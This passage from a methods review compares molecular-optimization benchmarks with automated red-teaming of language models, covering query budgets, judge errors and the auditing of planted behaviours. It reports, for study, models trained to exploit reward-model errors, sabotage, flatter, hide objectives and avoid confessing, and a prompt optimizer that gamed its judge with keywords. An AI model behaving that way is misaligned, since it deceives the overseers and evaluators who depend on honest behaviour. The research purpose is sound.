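GenMol and InVirtuoGen, newer methods that build molecules from fragments, led early, but the order had completely reversed by 10,000 calls. The later figures come from a single run per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

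The same researchers then added a surrogate to each method to choose which of its proposed molecules to test. At 1,000 calls, this improved the average score of the ten best molecules for all four methods. At 10,000 calls, it helped only GenMol and InVirtuoGen, perhaps because the other two had already learned enough from the scores without it. The budget covered oracle calls but not the computation for the surrogate or the extra candidates, which matters mainly when each oracle call uses few resources.

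A search can also benefit from oracle scores that aren't counted in its budget. The published version of GenMol starts from 100 fragments already ranked by the oracle, while Yang, Ling and colleagues started theirs from an unranked pool. The ten best molecules from their version averaged 0.542 after 1,000 calls. In another 2026 comparison, GenMol's ten best averaged 0.590 after only 210 calls. The different starting points may explain this gap, though the two comparisons also differed in other ways.

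Training is easy to count for REINVENT because it learns during the run, so every molecule it scores counts toward its budget. Systems with a separate training stage need more careful accounting. In *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose among chemical reactions suggested by a language model. Each of the 25 training steps used 300 oracle calls for training and 100 for evaluation, which split the 10,000 calls into 7,500 and 2,500. They excluded molecules found during training from the results. Even so, the policy's ten best molecules averaged 0.592 across 14 tasks, compared with 0.554 for the best rival and 0.524 for Graph GA. The count of oracle calls is strict, but it leaves out about 40 hours of computation per task. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026)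 similarly plots scores against the oracle calls used in online training.

Stored data is harder to account for in a call budget. *MolMem* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a budget of 500 oracle calls, but its system can also look up 2.8 million molecules with precomputed properties. These include QED, an estimate of how much a molecule resembles a drug, which is also one of the scores in the paper's tests. A baseline that only retrieved molecules from a database succeeded in 68.5% of cases on QED, compared with 59.5% for Graph GA. It makes sense for a chemist to use stored data, but a comparison on 500 calls then measures the data as well as the search.

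Papers also differ in how they compare a short run with longer ones. In *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design* (2026), the search stops after 100 calls and its score stays fixed while rival methods continue to 1,000. *SEISMO* (2026), which tests a language-model optimizer, does the same after 50 calls. This is fairly cautious, because the method that stops gets no credit for possible later improvements. But a reader who sees only the final totals could easily miss that one method used a tenth of the calls. Totals from different versions of PMO aren't comparable, since they may cover different numbers of calls, tasks or top molecules.

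### Language models as optimizers

Language models are trained on a lot of chemistry text, so they can propose sensible molecules from the start. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on all 23 PMO tasks without extra chemistry training. The model received the scores of ten random molecules and then proposed 20 batches of ten, for a total of 210 oracle calls.

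Claude Opus 5's ten best molecules scored 0.596 on average, about the same as GenMol's 0.590. ExLLM, which also uses a language model but with a more elaborate search procedure, averaged 0.738. On four example tasks, the older methods needed at least three times as many calls to match Claude Opus 5, and many needed 20 to 40 times as many. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5 did better when it kept the whole search in one conversation than when it saw only the earlier molecules and scores, apparently because its earlier reasoning was also useful.

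These are strong results for a general-purpose model, but some of them may come from memory. Hu and colleagues found clear evidence of the model relying on memory in a separate experiment with mathematical functions often used to test optimizers. Claude Opus 5 often found the exact optimum of two five-dimensional functions, but it no longer did so when the researchers disguised them by rearranging and stretching the inputs and rescaling the outputs. Bayesian optimization performed about equally well on both versions. The model's reasoning showed that it had recognized some of the functions from their shapes and used prior knowledge of them.

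PMO is even easier to recognize, because 14 of its 23 task names contain the name of a drug or protein, and the structures of well-known drugs are widely available. In *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. Their agent, based on the small model GPT-4o mini, had 50 oracle calls per task. The standard version received each task's name, a description of the score and a list of relevant known molecules. They then removed this information in stages.

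| Method and information | Total over 23 tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent with name, description and known molecules | 14.44 |
| Agent with known molecules only | 13.98 |
| Fixed program with known molecules, no language model | 12.16 |
| REINVENT | 7.06 |
| Agent with name and description only | 6.07 |
| Agent told only the type of score | 5.39 |
| Agent with scores only | 4.85 |

These totals use the single best molecule at each point over 50 calls and have a maximum of about 22.5, so they aren't comparable with the original PMO scores.

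Most of the agent's success came from the list of known molecules. For a task that rewards activity against the dopamine D2 receptor, the list included haloperidol, a drug that acts on that receptor and scores about 0.99, so the agent could submit it and do almost nothing else. The fixed program tested the listed molecules, then made small changes to the best one, and scored 84% of the full agent's total. Without the list, the agent did worse than REINVENT.

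Qin and colleagues ran most conditions only once, but they repeated the main comparison three times on eight tasks. The agent's total fell from 5.55 to 1.77 when it had only the scores, so the effect was not a fluke. A stronger model might search better without help. *SEISMO*, which used Claude Opus 4.5, scored 18.12 with descriptions of the tasks and 8.50 without them. Removing the descriptions cut its total by more than half, though it still beat REINVENT's 7.06.

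A model may recognize the task even when the description is hidden. In one of five runs with the description hidden, the score jumped from 0.0002 to 0.64 at the third step, when Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a structure typical of drugs for the D2 receptor. That could have been a lucky guess, since the other four runs showed no such jump.

Using known molecules is reasonable in ordinary drug design, where a chemist would want the software to start from everything already known. It becomes a problem when a paper presents the result as evidence of efficient search and compares it with a method that didn't have access to those molecules. Some of the failure searches described earlier raise the same issue, such as REPRO, whose first messages included attacks that had already worked.

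Other systems depend much less on this kind of information. Li, Hou and colleagues removed the task descriptions from their system, and the average score fell only from 0.571 to 0.564. Their policy had thousands of scored molecules to learn from, which probably made the description almost redundant. Qin and colleagues also tested a genetic algorithm that uses a language model for its mutations. Without names, descriptions or known molecules, it scored 7.39 over 50 calls, slightly more than REINVENT. The language model still seems to help the search, but much less than the standard agent's result suggested.

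### Scores that are too easy to raise

A search can also look good because its oracle rewards something trivial. Several early papers tried to maximize LogP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. Adding carbon atoms always raises the estimated LogP, so the result depends mainly on how large a molecule the method may build. Gao and colleagues left LogP out of PMO for this reason. They kept QED, but even random sampling can reach its apparent maximum of 0.948, and the ten best methods scored almost the same on it, with AUCs from 0.934 to 0.941.

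Tests of whether a program can generate new molecules had a similar flaw. They often counted how many of its molecules were valid, different from each other and absent from a reference database. In 2019, Renz and colleagues described AddCarbon, which adds one carbon atom to known molecules. In Tripp and Hernández-Lobato's 2023 study, 100% of AddCarbon's molecules were valid and more than 99.8% were new and distinct, about the same scores as complicated neural networks got.

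More realistic oracles can still have shortcuts. Qin and colleagues built a test around AutoDock Vina, a program that estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein. Each search started from a given molecule and had 30 oracle calls to improve it. The score rewarded better predicted binding and resemblance to a drug, and penalized moving too far from the starting molecule. Their baseline was a random walk that attached a randomly chosen atom or small group, such as chlorine, to a ring in the molecule.

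| Method | Change in predicted binding energy (kcal/mol) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, single prompt | −0.36 | 0.51 |
| Language-model agent | −0.81 | 0.55 |
| Graph GA | −0.84 | 0.57 |
| Random walk | −0.98 | 0.58 |

A lower binding energy is better, so the random walk did better on both measures. Its results were better still in three further runs, with an average change of −1.11 and a combined score of 0.636. Vina tends to give better scores to larger and more fat-soluble molecules, so adding a single chlorine atom often improves the score by 0.5 to 1.5, and such a small edit rarely triggers the penalty. The random walk was strong partly because Qin and colleagues gave it a good set of edits. With only three kinds of addition instead of eight, its combined score fell to 0.51, below the agent's.

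The equivalent in failure search is a judge that flags every apology as a failure, and a simple baseline such as a random walk can help expose it.

PMO's main metric also does not measure variety. Ten near-copies of one molecule count as much as ten unrelated molecules with the same scores, so a method can improve its result by narrowing its search. Yang, Ling and colleagues saw this when they added their surrogate to GenMol. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the 100 best molecules. On a task involving the protein JNK3, diversity fell from 0.807 to 0.296. It recovered to 0.572 when the program chose molecules partly at random, favoring those with higher predicted scores. Across the benchmark, however, the best scores with this approach were generally no higher and often lower.

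The narrowing could stop REINVENT's search altogether. When the surrogate always kept the best half of each batch, REINVENT trained only on those molecules and began to generate the same ones repeatedly. Repeated molecules don't count as new oracle calls, so three of the six runs stalled before using up their budget, one after only 600 calls.

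## Scoring a search: discovery curves, distinct failures and judge errors

The molecular benchmarks showed that a ranking can depend on the metric and that a search can exploit its oracle. Scoring is even harder when the goal is to find varied failures, because someone has to decide which failures are distinct, and the judge is sometimes wrong about whether something is a failure.

### Final counts and discovery curves

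A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct failure modes found against the number of queries used. Suppose two methods, A and B, each have 1,000 queries. Method A finds 10 modes at an even pace over its first 200 queries, then nothing. Method B finds nothing in its first 500 queries, then 14 modes at an even pace over the rest.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Modes found by the end | 10 | 14 |
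| Average height of the curve | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Queries to the first mode | 20 | about 536 |

The average height of a discovery curve is the area under it divided by the query budget, as in PMO. Method A averages five failure modes over its first 200 queries and stays at ten for the other 800, so its average is (200 × 5 + 800 × 10) / 1,000 = 9.0. Method B finds none in its first 500 queries and averages seven over the other 500, so its average is 3.5.

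The final count is the right measure if the tester is certain to use the whole budget and nobody will act on the results before the end. The average height of the discovery curve is better if the search might be cut short or if developers start repairs as soon as failures are found. It equals the number of failure modes the tester would expect to have found if the search stopped at a random point in the budget. Method A is ahead at every stopping point before about query 857.

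The average height also depends on where the curve ends. If both methods continued to 3,000 queries without finding anything more, the averages would be 9.7 for A and 10.5 for B, and B would win only because of the extra 2,000 queries. Testers should therefore fix the budget in advance and publish the whole curve.

Neither number shows whether two searches found the same failures. *HoF-Bench* (2026) measured how many of 95 known software vulnerabilities language models could rediscover. Four passes by the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65. One pass by each of the four leading models together found 68 on average, so running a weaker model that misses different vulnerabilities can add more than running the strongest model again.

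### Success per query and success per goal

Many papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, report an "attack success rate" instead of a number of modes. The term can mean the share of queries that succeed or the share of goals reached at least once, and the two can differ widely. When Huang and colleagues compared *PROBELLM* with PAIR, PAIR eventually reached between 89% and 99% of its goals, but the target failed only 35% to 46% of the questions PAIR asked.

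The share of goals reached rises with the number of attempts even if the method learns nothing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. That paper sampled 392 responses to each request with its own method but only one with GCG. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

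Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but most of those methods seem to have done worse than repeating the plain request.

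When a search needs only one counterexample, the average number of queries to first success often leaves out the searches that never succeed. Suppose there are ten goals and a limit of 100 queries for each. One method reaches the five easy goals in ten queries each and never reaches the five hard ones. Another reaches the easy goals in ten queries each and the hard ones in 60. The average over successful searches is ten queries for the first method and 35 for the second. If an unsuccessful search counts as 100 queries, the first method's average rises to 55, which is worse than the second's 35.

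Testers can use success per query to estimate how many queries they need to find another example, but a method can score well by finding the same failure repeatedly. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into a test system in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, so it may be the better choice for mapping weaknesses. That depends on what counts as a different path, since some of the 98 may differ only trivially.

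### Sorting failures into modes

The easiest way to measure variety is to compare wording. The usual score, Self-BLEU, measures how many short word sequences each input shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety. It tends to rise with the number of inputs, because each one has more others to match. Lee and colleagues therefore compare methods by averaging the score over 100 random subsets of equal size. A search can still improve its score by paraphrasing a single idea. Using several text measures doesn't solve this if they all compare only wording. Those in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) did, and they all ranked the four versions of the larger attacker in the same order, with reinforcement learning last.

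Clustering failures by their embeddings can group paraphrases together, but a change of topic can make one weakness look like several. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that varied embeddings don't necessarily mean varied attack styles or kinds of harm. To bring failures with the same cause closer together, Huang and colleagues embed each question along with a description of the target's error. Their clustering program then finds dense groups and leaves the remaining failures unassigned. On Llama-3.1-8B, it left out 37% of the failures found by *PROBELLM*, 61% of those found by AutoDetect and 77% of those found by PAIR. The number of groups can also depend on the program's settings, so a tester who tries several can report the most flattering result. Huang and colleagues found their own groups stable across a range of settings.

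A language model can read the failures and name their causes, but the count then depends on how finely it labels them. *ProbeAgent*'s descriptions cover little more than two failures each on average, so some may describe the same weakness in different words. Huang and colleagues try to make the labels more precise by showing the model three typical failures from each group, plus some borderline ones. They pair each borderline failure with the most similar question that the target answered correctly, which helps the model describe where the weakness ends.

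Human reviewers can notice that failures share a cause even when they are worded differently. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal. When asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, it answered south. The questions share almost no words, but both wrong answers could come from a tendency to treat colder places as more northern.

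Reviewers can also inflate a count by splitting one cause into several. A sensible precaution is to mix the failures from all the methods and have two people group them without knowing which method found each one.

Software testing shows how large the inflation can be. Fuzzers try to crash software by sending it huge numbers of altered inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) traced nearly all the crashes in one program to nine bugs by checking which code changes fixed them. Grouping the crashes by the last three function calls gave 595 apparent bugs. The fuzzer's own test for new crashes, based on which parts of the code an input reached, gave 57,044. Grouping by function calls could also hide bugs. About 16% of these groups mixed crashes from different bugs, and one bug had no group to itself, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

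Even a correct grouping leaves the question of how evenly the failures are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen failures belong to different categories:

*D* = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ²

Here *p*ₖ is the share of failures in mode *k*. Suppose two searches each find 100 failures across ten modes. The first finds ten in each mode, so its *D* is 0.90. The second finds 91 in one mode and one in each of the others, so its *D* is 0.17. The *effective number* of modes, 1/Σₖ *p*ₖ², is 10 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The effective number shows how repetitive the results are, but the nine rare modes barely affect it, even though they may be the most useful finds. A count with a cap on each mode, like the one Huang and colleagues propose, includes them in full.

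### How the grouping can change the winner

The number of distinct failures a search finds depends on how the failures are grouped. Suppose one search makes the same false claim of expertise in 12 subjects, from tennis to chemistry, and the target abandons a correct answer each time. Another search stays on tennis and gets the same result with five kinds of pressure. Grouping by subject gives the first search 12 modes and the second one, while grouping by kind of pressure gives them one and five. If a single instruction to the target, such as "don't change a correct answer without new evidence", would prevent all 17 failures, grouping by fix gives each search one mode.

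The last grouping uses the fuzzing rule that failures are the same if one repair removes them. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this rule to check whether new tests of AI agents go beyond existing ones. A language model reads each unsafe case in an existing test suite and writes a short rule that would have prevented it. Chen and colleagues add a small set of these rules to the agent's instructions, one at a time, and rerun the new cases. Cases still unsafe under all the rules count as uncovered.

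In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 56.4% of the 500 cases from their generator remained uncovered, compared with 31.8% of those from a language model simply asked for unsafe cases. The result also depends on the agent. With GPT-5, only 9.8% of their generator's email cases remained uncovered, which they attribute to stronger safety training and to GPT-5 applying the rules more broadly. The measure counts uncovered cases, not the new rules needed to prevent them, so many of these cases could share one cause.

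A tester who can change the target's instructions can group failures in the same way, using one query per failure for each rule. Sorting 100 single-turn failures with five candidate rules takes up to 500 queries.

### What judge errors do to rare failures

Let α be the true failure rate, *h* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

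reported rate = *h*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose the target fails on 0.1% of queries, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. In 10,000 random queries, the target fails ten times. The judge catches nine of those failures but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable responses, so only nine of the roughly 109 flagged responses are real failures. If the target failed on 10% of queries instead, the same judge would flag about 990 responses, and 91% of them would be real failures.

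A judge can also be equally accurate on two targets and still make one look worse. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both targets have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable responses on the first target, but catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable responses on the second. The same bias can affect a comparison of search methods whose inputs produce different kinds of response.

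*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction, which amounts to solving the equation for α:

estimated α = (reported rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

In the first example, this correction turns the reported 1.09% into 0.1%. But if the tester estimates *f* as 1.05% instead of 1%, the result falls to 0.04%, and at 1.1% it is negative. Estimating *f* to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 150,000 responses that humans have labeled acceptable. Reading the 109 flagged responses is much easier. The correction is more useful for common failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested it and several alternatives in simulations with true rates of 10% to 90%. The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/(*h* − *f*)²,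 so a judge that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 40% of acceptable responses makes the margin of error about five times as wide as a perfect judge would.

No correction helps if the definition of failure is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage rules. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited complying with one and clearly allowed complying with two. They considered the other seven borderline.

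### Why stronger searches find more judge errors

A search method receives only the judge's score, so it can't distinguish real failures from false alarms. In the example with 109 flagged responses, false alarms are 11 times as common as the failures the judge catches, so a search for high scores will mostly find false alarms. False alarms also tend to come in groups. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which tests attacks in long conversations, notes that a judge that misjudges one conversation will probably misjudge similar ones. Once a search has found one false alarm, refining that input or looking for similar ones will lead to more.

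False alarms add up quickly in best-of-N. If the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, a target that never fails will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, and on 99% after 500.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked this kind of error using 6,642 human-labeled responses from five attacks on four open models. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, four specialized safety judges did little better than chance on average. One judge's accuracy fell to 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests. On one target, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

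The coin-flip result covers only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged, because people labeled only those. This left out nearly all the easy refusals. But a search would report the flagged responses as its successes, so the result is still a reason to doubt published success rates. The four judges are also fairly old, and current frontier models may do better.

Newer judges make mistakes too. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, studied an attacker trained against the safeguards of a financial-services system, with Opus 4.8 as the judge. They looked for attacks that the judge had scored as successes but where its written reasons suggested that it had credited the wrong thing. One of the researchers read the 274 cases they found and confirmed that the attacker hadn't achieved its goal in any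 of them. In the tennis example, the equivalent would be a judge that counts the target as giving up the answer when it correctly names Djokovic but gets the score wrong. The researchers chose the cases because they looked suspicious, so the number doesn't show how common such errors are. It also doesn't show that the attacker had learned to cause them.

Two other papers give clearer evidence of exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early version of Rainbow Teaming that used a classifier's estimate of harm as its score. The search produced text so strange that it confused the classifier as well as the target. The researchers switched to a judge that compares two responses, which was harder to fool. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote prompts to improve an AI system. The judge gave high scores to certain keywords, so the program made the system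 begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them.

### Checking the finds

Rescoring the results with a second judge that the search never used is the easiest check to add. *Red-TTT* (2026), which presents an attack that keeps training its attacker during the search, rescored its results with Gemini 3 Flash. Success rates fell for all methods under stricter judging, but the attack kept its lead over best-of-N. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison in four environments with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their generator still won in all four, but its lead fell from 25 points to 12 in the email environment and from 31 to 14 in the home-assistant one.

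The second judge should also rescore responses that the first one passed. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), Claude Haiku was both attacker and judge, so there was a worry that it might score its own attacks too generously. GPT-5.4 rescored 178 attempts, including 86 that Haiku had marked as unsuccessful. The two judges disagreed about whether there was any harm in 14 cases. In 11 of those, only GPT-5.4 found harm, so rescoring only the attempts that Haiku had marked as successful would have missed them.

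Raw agreement between judges can be misleading. If two judges each flag 95% of responses at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. *AdversaBench* (2026) therefore recommends Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random judges have a kappa of zero. The judges in *AgentRedBench* agreed on 92% of cases and had a kappa of 0.84, so their agreement was well above chance.

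But judges can agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges almost unanimously disagreed with the human labels, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped. Liu and colleagues trained a small model called Laya on Opus 4.8's verdicts. It agreed with Opus on 92% of test cases, but a model trained this way can learn Opus's mistakes. Jev, a separate model built for quick decisions, agreed with Opus only 80% of the time but rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. Some of those rejections may reflect general strictness, since Jev also rejected about a third of all the successes Opus credited.

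Human labels are therefore still necessary. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend using them alongside a held-out judge because rescoring REPRO's accepted attacks couldn't limit its rate of false finds. If there are only 109 flagged responses, people can read them all. Missed failures are much harder to measure. If reviewers read 300 of the 9,891 unflagged responses and find no failures, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses, or 99, could still be failures. Reading the unflagged responses with the highest scores usually makes more sense. If the tester also adjusts the judge to match human labels, the final check needs new examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with people on 80% of the small set used to adjust it but on only 52% of the full set.

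Testers should also resend each failing input, because a failure may not recur, as the low repeat rate in best-of-N attacks showed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a reproducibility rate alongside the rate of false positives found by experts. An input that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten repeats. Resending inputs doesn't reveal consistent judge errors, because a judge that scores a response wrongly once will probably do so again.

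The remaining check is whether ordinary users would write such an input. *DiveR-CT* (2024) compared generated prompts with a collection of prompts that people had written to test models. The untrained attacker's prompts were the most similar to the human ones but succeeded much less often. That collection shows how testers write, so real user messages are a better reference if the tester has them. The tester can also rewrite a strange input in plain language and send it again. If the target no longer fails, the failure probably matters little for everyday use, but it may still matter for security because an attacker can copy the strange wording.

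## Running a fair comparison of automated auditors

Even when the score is well chosen, one automated auditor may beat another only because it had more queries, better settings or prior knowledge of the failures. The molecular benchmarks suggest ways to prevent this, though some need to be adapted for language models.

### The procedure

1. *Fix the access and the budget.* The organizers decide what every method may see and control, and how many target queries it may use, including any for training. This is PMO's main lesson, and it carries over directly. They should set several budgets, because rankings in chemistry reversed between 1,000 and 10,000 calls. They should also record tokens, money and time, because a proposer can cost more than the target. All the methods need the same goal, too. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which measures unfairness between groups, spends its queries on narrowing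 an estimate, so its method would probably do badly in a contest to find the most failures.

2. *Choose several kinds of failure.* No method won on every PMO task, so Gao and colleagues recommend testing any general-purpose method on several types of oracle. EMBER's uneven results across its three tasks suggest that the same advice applies to language models.

3. *Choose the targets.* Molecular design is only a partial guide here, because its oracle is both the task and the thing under test. Its warning about trivial oracles does apply, since a target that fails on half of all inputs will make every method look good. The organizers should pick targets whose failures range from common to very rare, and save the exact versions. They should also include clean models, which have no planted failure, to see which methods raise false alarms.

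4. *Include strong, simple baselines.* Best-of-N with the same proposer is the minimum, and a plain genetic algorithm is easy to add. Old methods beat most of the newer ones in PMO, and the lesson carries over, since best-of-N has also beaten more elaborate searches for failures.

5. *Tune every method equally, on separate tasks.* Better settings overturned PMO's ranking within two years. PMO's own tuning used two of the 23 tasks that counted toward the final score, so a new benchmark should be stricter. Skapars and Manino tuned every method on 15 scenarios that they generated separately from the 100 test scenarios. Tuning a search for failures uses target queries, so each method should get the same allowance.

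6. *Run several seeds.* A seed fixes the random choices in one run. Gao and colleagues advise reporting the whole distribution of results, and they suggest that the worst run may matter more than the average when each test is expensive. This carries over, but failure searches need more runs, because the target's answers vary as well as the search.

7. *Score with a held-out judge.* PMO didn't need one, because its oracle's score is correct by definition. The nearest lesson is the docking program whose score a random walk could raise by adding chlorine atoms. In failure search, the judge that guides a method shouldn't also decide whether it won.

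8. *Publish every query.* Gao and colleagues released their code and results, and other researchers went on to find faults in the benchmark's methods. A full log of a failure search would also let readers regroup the failures and see whether the winner changes. If the tests are harmful, the organizers may have to publish only the scores and share the successful inputs with vetted researchers.

### Where the analogy with molecules breaks down

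In PMO, a method that proposes the same molecule twice can reuse the first score, because a molecule's score never changes. An audit has to count a repeated input as a new query, since the target model may give a different response each time. For the same reason, one failing response is weaker evidence than one high-scoring molecule.

Judge errors can also reverse a result. Suppose one method reports 60 failures, of which 30 are real, and another reports 50, of which 45 are real. The first method ranks higher on the judge's count, even though it found 15 fewer real failures. This can't happen in PMO, where a molecule with a high score counts as a success even if it is useless.

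Chemists could rerun PMO's tasks years later, but a comparison on a commercial model may be impossible to repeat because the provider can update or retire the model at any time. Even two methods tested a month apart may have been run on different versions of the model. Open models with saved weights avoid this problem. If the organizers include a commercial model, they should run all the methods over the same days and send the model a fixed set of inputs at the start and end to check for changes.

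PMO and failure search also have different aims. A method that keeps refining one discovery can do well on PMO, but in a failure search it might find only one failure mode.

Language models that design molecules may have been trained on text that contains the answers, and those that look for failures have probably been trained on even more of them. Their training text likely includes papers on sycophancy, collections of jailbreaks and sometimes the benchmark itself. As with known drugs, this prior exposure is useful in practice, but in a comparison it can be mistaken for efficient search. It also makes scores from different years hard to compare, because newer proposers have been trained on more of this material.

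Organizers can limit this problem by giving every method the same proposer and by planting new failures that they keep private until the comparison is over. They can measure what remains of the problem with a zero-query baseline, in which the proposer guesses the failures from the task description without querying the target, so only results above that baseline are evidence of search.

### Planted behaviors as an answer key

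Nobody knows how many failure modes an ordinary model has. A search that finds 12 may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. So researchers plant behaviors in a model, called a *model organism*, and check how many an auditor finds. The simplest way to plant a behavior is to describe it in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, is more durable.

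In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score AI responses during training, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the hidden objective. The model had 53 biases, such as always preferring recipes that contain chocolate, according to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. So one model can hold the many planted behaviors needed to test the variety of failures an auditor finds.

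Each model with a planted flaw should be paired with a control model that lacks it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five models with planted flaws, including one that completes only 25% to 60% of a list of tasks and one that approves of flawed arguments. Each has a control trained on the same user messages but with well-behaved responses, so an auditor can't succeed just by detecting that a model was fine-tuned.

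Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also used clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two clean ones. This is encouraging, but with only two clean models, the result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 78% at 95% confidence.

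### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale, using 14 behaviors planted in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary conversation. Others have narrow triggers. One version of the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

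Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. One method trained them only on responses with the admissions removed, and the other, KTO, also trained them away from their original confessions. Applying every combination to 14 behaviors produced 56 models. They report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage and about 2% after KTO.

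The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it investigated one model, writing 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. A run succeeded if a language-model judge marked any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of 13 sets of tools 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

In one set, the agent could only chat with the target and write system prompts. Each of the others added one tool:

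- *Prefilling* forces the target's response to begin with chosen words.
- *User sampling* makes the target write the user's message.
- *Text completion* makes the target continue a piece of raw text, outside any conversation.
- *Petri transcripts* come from Petri, a separate auditor that had already questioned the target.
- *White-box tools* read or alter the target's internal activations. There were five of these.
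- *Scaffolded tools* are versions of the first three in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 inputs at once, and the agent receives all the responses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Unscaffolded versions of these tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
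| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

A tool can help an auditing agent by suggesting what to test. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that praises Anthropic researchers, because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. When scaffolded user sampling made the target write users' messages, the target invented users who worked there. With that clue, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

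How the models were trained affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded on 22.2% of runs with the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had KTO training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it on both groups with KTO training. A benchmark built only from the easiest group would have made most of the tools look useful.

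Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Petri's summaries distracted the agents that read them. These agents questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued leads from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were wrong for these models.

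By the standards of the procedure above, AuditBench is strong on variety of targets and repeated runs but weaker on budgets. Its 25,000-token limit covers only what the agent writes, so ten calls to a scaffolded tool can send 1,000 inputs to the target and use very little of the limit. None of the 13 sets of tools sends a large batch of ordinary chat messages, which would be the closest equivalent of best-of-N, so it is unclear how much of the scaffolded tools' lead comes from the special formats and how much from extra queries. The formats also require more access than most commercial providers offer.

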